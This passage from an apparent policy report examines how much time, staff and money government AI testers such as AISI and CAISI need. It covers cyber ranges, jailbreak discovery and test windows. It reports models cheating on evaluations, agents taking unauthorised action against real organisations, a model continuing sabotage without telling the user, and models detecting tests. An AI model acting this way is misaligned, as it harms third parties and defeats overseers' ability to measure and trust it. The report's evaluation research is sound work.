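But as models improve, testers need longer tasks. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the longest task a model can manage grows nearly sixfold in a year. With the steeper trend that AISI found at large budgets, it could grow about 17-fold. If token use rises in proportion, each attempt at the hardest tasks would cost between half and 1.3 times as much as a year earlier. Repeating old tests therefore becomes very cheap, while testing the limits of the newest models may not get much cheaper.

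### Zero Energy: five months to build, solved on first use

According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI began building harder practice networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

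AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many recommended security practices.

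AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in each of its 11 completed attempts, while the still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the cost of a typical run:

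| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 50-million-token cap from March, at least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures.

The successful runs cost roughly $6,700 in total, if the medians are close to the averages. One engineer on £60,000 a year would earn £25,000 in five months, and AISI needed a team, an outside company and government security experts. For tests like this one, skilled labour costs far more than computing, and AISI may soon have to pay for it again. If new models solve Zero Energy every time, AISI can no longer use the success rate to tell which is better, though it can still compare the time and cost of a run.

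Long runs also use up calendar time. AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to Constantin. The institute could run many attempts at once, but spending more would not have shortened a 15-hour attempt. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, the testers could lose almost two of the four days to a fault that forced them to start again.

The results don't show that these models could break into any well-defended company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human defenders watched the network, and AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human helper could have improved the results.

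Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded every time in two of Irregular's sets of smaller tasks, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that its abilities didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers used different targets, so both results could be right.

### How many hours it takes to break a safeguard

Safeguard tests depend more on human effort. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. They needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second.

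The 40-fold increase suggests that the safeguards improved, but it also means that a small team needs much more time to test them. An expert with half a day would have broken the first model easily and found nothing in the second, and might have wrongly concluded that the second was secure. Another 40-fold increase would bring the work to about 280 hours, or seven weeks for one person. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers don't all invest equally in safeguards.

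Public competitions can supply a lot of labour cheaply. In 2025 the company Gray Swan, with support from AISI, invited people to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A government couldn't hire that many attackers for a few weeks, but it also couldn't show competition entrants secret intelligence about real threats.

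Software can now do some of the attacking. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also uses intensive automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks and train its models against them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra, compared with two or three for Sol. Software can make 12 attempts in moments, so the higher refusal rate protects much better against an amateur who gives up quickly than against an automated attack.

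In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared manual and automated attacks, using records from an online platform where users try to break AI systems. Automated attacks succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, though, people who succeeded by hand often did so about five times faster. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an automated attack may already have been more skilled, so automation probably explains only part of the difference in success rates.

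### Cheating and the work of reading transcripts

A model cheats when it passes a test in a way its designers didn't intend, for instance by finding the answer somewhere instead of breaking into the system. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the transcripts to catch it.

Reading the full record of a run takes a long time. Most of the 73 million tokens in a typical Zero Energy run were probably repeats, because an agent rereads its record at every step. But if only 1 percent was new text, that would be about 550,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 36 hours to read one run and about 440 hours to read all twelve. Raising the token budget therefore increases the computing bill and, unless staff read only samples, the time they spend reading.

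AISI has built tools to reduce this work. Inspect Scout helps analyse transcripts, and a newer tool, Transect, helps testers follow an agent's work, pick out what needs a closer look and check conclusions against the transcript.

Careful reading also matters for safety. AISI described a 2026 exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two practice networks. It discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It then had to investigate, publish an incident report and improve the security of its testing systems. Experiments that count only tokens and successes leave out this work.

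### Whether AI can replace scarce testers

AI can already do some of a security tester's work. AISI reported that its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for security faults in a copy of their own research platform, and that they found and fixed several real ones. The exercise needed people from AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams, and AISI did not compare them with a team working without AI. It therefore shows that models can help specialists, but not how many they could replace.

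AI is most useful as a tester where a computer can check the result, such as whether an automated attacker has got a model to stop refusing or a hacking agent has found the flag. It is harder to check whether a transcript summary has left out something important. If an AI assistant made the same mistake as the agent that processed 49 items out of millions, it could report that it had found no cheating after reading almost none of the transcripts. A tester would have to check some of them by hand to catch this.

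People also step in when a test goes wrong for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may get stuck on a CAPTCHA or a broken server even though it could do the rest of the task. A person can clear such obstacles in a handful of runs but not in hundreds, so tests of long, realistic tasks tend to have small samples.

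A testing body could reasonably use AI for repeated attacks and first readings, and save its specialists for designing tests and judging doubtful results. That would let the same staff test more, but it wouldn't remove the shortage. Zero Energy shows that designing a hard test can take far longer than running it.

### Other dangers

Most of these measurements come from hacking and software, where success is easy to verify. AISI has tested its power law only in those two fields. Something similar may happen elsewhere. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests agents on laying out electronic circuits, some agents worked longer and used more tools on larger circuits. But GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with about 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with more than 34 million, so the number of tokens a model uses is a poor guide to how well it uses them.

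Ability in biology and chemistry is harder to measure, because a model can't test its own advice in a laboratory and a government can't safely let someone try to make a weapon. Scores on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to this kind of advice, barely changed with longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this could be because the AI marker missed better answers, or because their scaffolding didn't suit the task. In either case, a bigger token budget would help less than giving experts time to write a better marking scheme.

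Some work in biology resembles software work. In October 2026, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. An agent can run and correct such a program, so a test with a small token budget could underestimate the agent's ability, as it could in software. For tests of whether a model can talk people into false beliefs, the main cost is likely to be recruiting enough participants.

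## Test reports: how long governments get with each model

In the few cases with public dates, AISI had three to six working days with a frontier model before release, and CAISSI, then called CAISI, had about a week. Most of these dates come from system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models.

### Days with each model

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered the test windows that developers and outside testers had disclosed up to April 2026. The author did the research with an AI model and spot-checked it, so some dates could be wrong. The last row of the table comes from Constantin's report on AISI's November test.

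| Model | AISI's access | In working days | CAISSI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | From 7 days before release | 5 at most | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days | About 6 | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days | 3 | One week |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 4 days | 4 at most | No figure |

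Anthropic described AISI's access to Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". The time for testing was probably shorter than the table suggests, because testers first have to connect their tools to the model, and the developer needs their findings before the launch if it is going to act on them.

Three working days may be enough for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to run its light, automated test, but not to check and report the results as well. In October 2024, AISI estimated that its heaviest test takes several weeks. If that estimate still holds, AISI could not have finished the test on any model in the table before the model's release, unless it had started on an earlier version.

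Private testers have had short windows too. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in 2025. But it received GPT-5 four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks, so developers can give outsiders much longer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to design.

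AISI can publish quickly when a model attracts attention. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI may have started testing before the announcement, so the six days don't measure how long it had with the model.

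In November 2024 the UK's AISI and its US counterpart also published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working jointly can let them test more in a short window, since each body can take different tasks.

### What access the testers had

OpenAI gave both bodies two versions of GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. One was close to the planned launch version, and the other refused fewer requests about hacking. CAISI's experts used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused to help.

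AISI got more access for GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI protects that model with a second AI system, which monitors conversations and blocks dangerous answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies it enforces, and could immediately see how the safeguards had classified each attempt. Real attackers see none of this. A tester who knows why an attempt failed can improve the next one straight away, so good access partly makes up for a short testing period. It also means AISI probably needs fewer hours to break a safeguard than an outsider would.

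AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, but not that of the two older models it used for comparison. Only OpenAI could have provided that access. Without it, AISI could not reliably tell whether Sol behaved better or worse than the older models in tests that relied on reading the reasoning.

### What the testers could not finish

AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because OpenAI sent it a version with a configuration error. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks that its private testers had found and verified. Extra staff at AISI would not have helped, but a longer testing window might have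 given OpenAI time to send a corrected version.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI improved it. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked on blocking each one, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI itself had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is $700,000, about 5 percent of CAISI's yearly funding. The best jailbreak it found worked on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI's repairs. Four private red teams also attacked the safeguards for more than a month. AISI's people still kept finding new jailbreaks, which suggests that skilled human attackers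 can find weaknesses that large automated searches and other testers miss.

Some results were uncertain because the samples were small. On AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7 percent of the time, plus or minus 15.9 points, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, plus or minus 19.2. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its short tasks, but the lead was within the margin of error. Halving such a margin takes roughly four times as many tasks, and people have to write the extra ones. The long tests also have small samples. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. The GPT-5.6 card reports 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

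AISI also saw GPT-5.5 still improving at the largest token budgets it used, so it had not found the limit of the model's ability.

More time would have solved only some of these problems. AISI looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case when it simply gave the model research tasks. It called the evidence "initial", partly because it had tried a limited range of scenarios, which a longer test could widen. The other reason was that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested, in 3.2 percent of runs in one experiment and 9 percent in another. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, however long the test lasts.

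### Rules on test time

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to setting a minimum test window. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and most systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most powerful models. miclchen notes that AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, has the same figure for substantially new systems. AISI's known test windows were 15 to 30 percent as long. But the code is voluntary and gives a British body like AISI no right to that time.

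President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set a maximum instead. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain how it is meant to work:

1. Government agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
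3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", chosen together with the government, before it goes to everyone else.

The order does not authorise a licensing requirement, and a developer can refuse access without penalty. Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, expect that refusing could still hurt a developer's chances of winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner for early access to models.

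An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order gave the government 90 days. The White House postponed the signing for about two weeks amid industry complaints about overregulation, and the final version allowed 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so a tester would have to use almost all of the American maximum to meet the minimum in the EU's guideline.

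The order selects models for their hacking ability. If a model were dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking, its developer would get no request for early access under the order, and CAISSI would have to rely on its own voluntary agreements. The order also gives testers no remedy if they run out of time, whereas drug regulators, who also work to deadlines, can refuse to approve a drug.

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. The White House finalised the resulting framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Without the text, outsiders can't tell when the 30 days start, which agency does the testing or what happens if it asks for more time.

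GPT-5.6 was an early trial of the idea. The security news site teiss reported that OpenAI held back the public release while it worked with the administration on the framework, and that the company warned this degree of government access should not become permanent. Transformer found that CAISSI was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved the model, so delaying a release doesn't guarantee that the official testers have more influence over it.

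### How many models are in test at once

Longer windows would put more pressure on staff. For a steady flow of models, a rule from queueing theory known as Little's law gives the average workload:

models in test at once = releases per day × days per test

If developers release 24 frontier models a year and each test lasts 30 days, a government that tests them all will be testing an average of about two models at a time (24/365 × 30).

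A team that tested one model at a time, for 30 days each, could complete about 12 tests a year. With 24 releases a year, its backlog would grow by about 12 models annually. If each test lasted only eight days, the same team could complete about 45 a year and would have time to spare. Short windows can therefore hide a shortage of testers. If every developer offered AISI 30 days, AISI would need at least two testing teams, in addition to the people who build tasks and do research.

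Two teams wouldn't be enough, because releases don't arrive at even intervals. If releases came at random and testers started on each one immediately, an average of two models in testing would mean four or more on about one day in seven, and none on about as many days. Releases probably cluster more than chance would predict, because companies watch each other's launches.

Some developers now release models much faster. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, if each model were tested for 30 days, an average of 2.4 Google models would be in testing at any time. With three developers releasing that quickly, the average would be more than seven.

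A testing body can save work by testing only the strongest model in a family. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and AISI's published results are for Sol, the largest. In one of its own assessments, OpenAI concluded that Sol couldn't carry out the most dangerous kinds of cyberattack, then applied that conclusion to the two smaller models. This shortcut is reasonable for capabilities but riskier for safeguards. Luna, the smallest model, lacks one of the protections that OpenAI added to the other two, so a safeguard test of Sol is weak evidence of how hard it is to misuse Luna.

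### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Money could not have solved the problem, because Anthropic offered the model only to a group of American organisations, so AISI couldn't test it after the launch as an ordinary customer.

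On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

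The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. At 24 releases a year, about one new model would come out in 17 days, and two or three in 40.

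AISI still published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, after the request, though it may have done the testing beforehand. The evaluation found that in simulations the model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A rule that the United States always tests first would cause problems even if it never completely blocked AISI from testing. If the American review took the full 30 days and AISI then needed eight, the developer would have to wait 38 days to release its model, compared with 30 if the two governments tested at the same time. A company in a hurry would be tempted to skip the British test, which is voluntary.

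### Models tested and flaws found

AISI had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, on DSIT's count, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Some of the results for GPT-5.6 give an idea of what such tests produce:

- The model completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts.
- It tried to cheat in 12 percent of AISI's hacking samples, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5.
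- When AISI placed it in the middle of an act of sabotage that had already begun, it carried on in about 1 percent of cases, usually without telling the user.
- Given an impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

CAISSI looks much less productive by this measure, since Transformer found no flaws credited to it in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. This may be partly because the two bodies did different jobs. OpenAI describes CAISSI's cyber work on GPT-5.5 as a capability evaluation. CAISSI found the model better than earlier GPT models at hacking puzzles and discovering vulnerabilities, and slightly more useful to experts than GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI measured capabilities too, but it also attacked the safeguards. Counting flaws favours the body that tests safeguards, because those tests produce a list of jailbreaks rather than a capability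 score.

CAISSI does appear in other developers' reports. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on red-teaming with CAISSI among its biological tests. A count of flaws also gives each one the same weight, although a universal jailbreak is far more serious than a trick that works on one question.

### What never reaches the public

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments, which had been outsiders' best source of information about its work. CAISSI had published reports on some models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Budd (2026), a US senator, argued that CAISSI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the officials to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". He also pointed out that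 the June order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the government's assessments of hacking ability with developers and researchers.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. Those reasons apply much less to the length of a test, the number of people who worked on it or the parts they didn't finish. Publishing this information would let Congress and others judge whether CAISI has enough time and staff.

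CAISI has been silent, so most of the public evidence about its tests comes from the companies whose models it examines. Developers write the system cards and decide how much of an outside tester's work to describe. They have some reason to omit a very short testing period, which would make their testing look careless, though Anthropic disclosed that AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. They might also omit a long, uneventful test. The known testing periods could therefore be shorter or longer than usual, and there is no reliable way to correct for this.

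miclchen's list gives AISI's test windows for only three models, all of them Anthropic's. That is at most a tenth of the models AISI had tested by July 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives the date its private red teams got access, 3 June, but no dates for AISI.

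## Cost estimates: what a fully staffed testing body would need

Three American policy groups have estimated what it would cost to adequately staff and equip the Commerce Department's AI testing center, then called CAISI. Their estimates range from $59 million to $155 million a year, not counting any building costs. The center had about $15 million in 2026. The groups differ mainly over how many people the center needs and whether it should have its own secure computers.

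### The Institute for Progress estimate

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, priced two versions of the center: a "limited" one at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one at $84 million. It started with the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary had given the center, and built up the cost as follows:

1. It priced each post at about $350,000 a year. The salary is $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying by 1.8 covers benefits and running costs, in roughly the proportion found in NIST's own budget.
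2. It estimated the cost of four lines of work, which add up to $52 million in the equipped version.
3. It added leaders and support staff, with about one support post for every six to ten technical ones.
4. It added 10 percent of staff costs for other overheads.
5. It added 10 percent of the resulting sum for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing.

Dividing the cost of each line by $350,000 gives the number of posts, if the four lines consist entirely of staff costs:

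| Line of work (equipped version) | Yearly cost | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 149 |

At most three quarters of the $52 million is for testing, since the two middle lines also cover standards and research on how other countries use AI.

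For a center with *N* posts, the steps amount to

yearly cost = *N* × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ *N* × $454,000

By this formula, $84 million pays for about 185 posts and $26 million for about 57. The equipped center would have around 36 leaders and support staff on top of the 149 technical staff. The stated ratio of one support post for every six to ten technical ones would give only 15 to 25 support posts, and a total of $74 million to $79 million. Leadership posts may make up the difference, and the think tank describes its figure as "up to" $84 million.

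The limited center would run basic tests on new American and foreign models to check whether they help with weapons or hacking, or contain hidden backdoors or Chinese propaganda. The equipped center would run more tests more often. It would also work closely with the intelligence agencies and help set up a body through which power companies, banks and others could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

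### Two other proposals

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) propose a smaller plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. They list 100 posts at $342,000 each, including ten cyber experts, ten biologists, ten people to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and 20 general AI scientists and evaluators. Contracts, grants, events and travel add $20 million and computing adds $5 million, for a total of $59.2 million.

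The two think tanks give similar estimates of the cost of each staff position, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both started with a salary near the top of the federal scale and added about 80 percent.

The most expensive plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes an enlarged center called "CAISI+". It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

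| | Limited center | Equipped center | 100-post center | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $26 million | $84 million | $59.2 million | $67–155 million |
| Setup cost | None given | None given | None given | $155–275 million |
| Staff | About 57 (implied) | About 185 (implied) | 100 | 80–150 technical staff |
| Computing | About $1.8 million a year (implied) | About $5.7 million a year (implied) | $5 million a year | Own high-security site, plus shared government computers |

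Over five years, including setup, CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for the equipped center. Secure computing probably explains much of the gap. Some tests need full access to a model's weights, so the center would have to run the model on its own machines, where a foreign state might try to steal it. Other tests would use secrets about nuclear weapons design. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a site that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It argues that no existing data center is secure enough, so the government would have to pay for new research as well as construction.

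The chips would be a small part of the setup cost. The memo cites an estimate that a testing cluster needs only 128 to 512 chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, or 13 percent of even the lowest setup figure.

The secure site would also need staff and maintenance, which would help explain the higher yearly cost. At $350,000 each, 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $28 million to $53 million, well under half of the plan's yearly budget. The rest would have to cover computing, support staff, research and a new emergency role advising the president.

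A government could postpone much of this spending. Developers already let the center test models on the companies' own servers, and the memo suggests starting with classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Until it had a secure site, though, the center couldn't safely hold a company's most valuable weights.

### Where the staffing numbers come from

The Institute for Progress estimated how many people the center needed by talking to members of leading AI evaluation organizations and looking at the staffing of similar bodies, such as Britain's AISI. This is a sensible way to find out what a testing body like the existing ones would cost. But it can't show that those bodies are the right size, and the people who run them have reasons to want more staff.

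None of the three proposals estimates how spending would affect the number of flaws found. A center with 185 people might find many more dangerous weaknesses than one with 57, or only a few more if developers still gave it a week with each model. The authors all favor a larger center, which may have influenced their choices about which jobs it should do and how many people each requires, though it doesn't make their arithmetic wrong. The Institute for Progress calls $84 million an "exceptional return on investment" and compares it with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The comparison shows that the United States could afford the center, but not what the testing would achieve.

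The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave testing the same share of its government budget as Britain does. This is a weak basis for an estimate, because the number of models to test and the time it takes to find a jailbreak don't depend on the size of a country's budget.

The $850 million figure is also hard to reproduce. According to Egan and colleagues, the center's $10 million was 0.00014 percent of the federal budget in 2025, which puts that budget at about $7 trillion and makes $850 million 0.012 percent of it. AISI's £66 million would be 0.012 percent of £550 billion, but British public spending is more than £1.2 trillion a year. As a share of that total, AISI's budget would be equivalent to less than $400 million in the United States. The Institute for Progress may have used a narrower measure of British spending or a larger budget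 for AISI.

### Changing the assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most to the $84 million estimate:

| Change | New yearly total |
|---|---|
| Each post costs $270,000 | $65 million |
| No separate 10 percent for overheads | $76 million |
| Twice as many people to monitor AI and run tests | $102 million |
| Each post costs $500,000 | $120 million |
| Ten times as much computing | $135 million |

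The $270,000 figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office (2024), which advises Congress on the cost of bills and has no stake in the size of the center. The office used it as the average for a NIST employee in 2025 when estimating the cost of a bill on voluntary AI guidelines. That work probably required less specialized staff than testing frontier models does, so $270,000 is likely too low for technical staff. It may be about right for administrators, whom the Institute for Progress prices at the top of the federal scale, like everyone else.

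I chose the higher figure of $500,000 to illustrate what could happen if the center had to compete harder for specialists. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that senior researchers and team leaders would need pay above the ordinary limit. In its formula, a higher cost per post also raises the budget for contracts and computing, even though better-paid testers don't necessarily use more of either.

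Removing the 10 percent for overheads makes a smaller difference. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's internal running costs, so the estimate may count some overheads twice.

Computing is the least certain item. The Institute for Progress sets it at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overheads:

- Staff and overheads: $84 million ÷ 1.18 ≈ $71.2 million
- Computing: 8 percent of $71.2 million ≈ $5.7 million
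- Total with ten times the computing: $84 million + 9 × $5.7 million ≈ $135 million

How much computing a testing body needs depends on the number of models, the length of the tasks and the number of attempts, rather than on the size of the payroll. A set of week-long hacking tasks might cost about $2.3 million per model at recent prices, if each attempt used a billion tokens. The $5.7 million would then cover two models. Running the set on 24 models a year would cost $55 million, close to the tenfold case, and would test only one subject.

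A tenfold rise is far from certain. The price of a given level of performance is falling quickly, most models don't need the longest tests, and developers could let the center use their models for free. But a center that set its computing budget at a fixed share of salaries might have to stop its tests while the models were still improving.

### How long a test stays useful

The Institute for Progress expects most of the center's early technical work to go into building tests. It argues that the tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the staff who built them can move on to other work, such as running them.

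AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests a much shorter life for tests of the most advanced abilities. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a new model solved it on first use. Written tests can wear out quickly too. Egan and colleagues report scores on a set of PhD-level science questions: 36 percent for OpenAI's best model in 2023, 77 percent in 2024, when a model first beat human experts, and 85 percent in 2025. At 85 percent, the test has little room left to measure improvement.

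Other tests should last longer. A list of harmful requests that a model should refuse stays useful as models become more capable, although testers have to find new ways to word the requests. Old capability tests can also show when a cheap or freely downloadable model reaches a level that only the best models had reached before. The claim of "many years" is therefore more plausible for tests of safeguards and weaker models than for tests of what the strongest models can do.

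If the hardest tests last only months, the 70 people who develop tests and standards would be too busy replacing those tests to help elsewhere, so the center would have to hire more people whenever it had more models to test. Doubling the 39 posts for monitoring AI and running tests would add about $18 million a year. The Institute for Progress itself describes testing for backdoors and resistance to attack as an open research problem, on which many more people could work before returns diminished. This also makes it doubtful that the work of developing tests would soon be finished.

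### What current proposals would pay for

Funding proposals in Washington range from well below the cost of the limited center to above the cost of the equipped one. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $27 million for the center, enough for about 59 posts under the Institute for Progress formula. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, enough for about 44 posts.

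A broader draft bill would authorize $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would fund about 220 posts at the same rate. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the money would cover fiscal years 2027 to 2029, and that the center could pay "critical technical experts" above normal government limits. Higher salaries would reduce the number of posts it could fund. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately, because an authorization only permits spending.

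The administration could move money to the center without waiting for a new appropriation. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that managers can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. Raising the center's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other research.

### Borrowing and sharing staff

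The center can also add staff without paying for every post. Another agency can lend an employee and keep paying the salary, or experts from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security can help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Agencies can pay the center to test models for them, which brings in money but adds to its workload.

In December 2025 NIST invited experts to join the center through guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits, as well as through ordinary federal jobs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

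The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists. The foundation could pay for fellowships that bring specialists into the center for a year or two. If AI developers donated, however, the center would be accepting help from companies whose models it tests. The Institute for Progress wants the foundation to supplement public money, and warns that borrowing staff and similar measures would not be enough even for the limited center.

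The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* predicts that the Commerce Department will struggle with its large share of the Action Plan, and proposes a new laboratory for the department. If an outside organization ran the laboratory, as universities and companies run most of the Energy Department's, it could set salaries outside the federal pay scale. That might make hiring easier, but it would not lower the cost of employing specialists.

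### Surge capacity

Surge capacity is a pool of outside experts, arranged in advance, whom a government can call in quickly for a crisis or a peak in work. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), the Institute for Law & AI examined how the United States could create such a pool. The researchers interviewed current and former officials, consulted AI security experts outside government, and studied public information and federal hiring rules. They considered only American citizens, because others generally can't get security clearance. They call their map of outside talent a best guess, because companies are reluctant to reveal what expertise they have.

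They found that most of the relevant expertise is outside government. At the time, the Commerce Department's center had slightly more than 20 staff. Keeping hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive pay would be too expensive, in their view, since top researchers at AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. They compared three quicker ways to hire:

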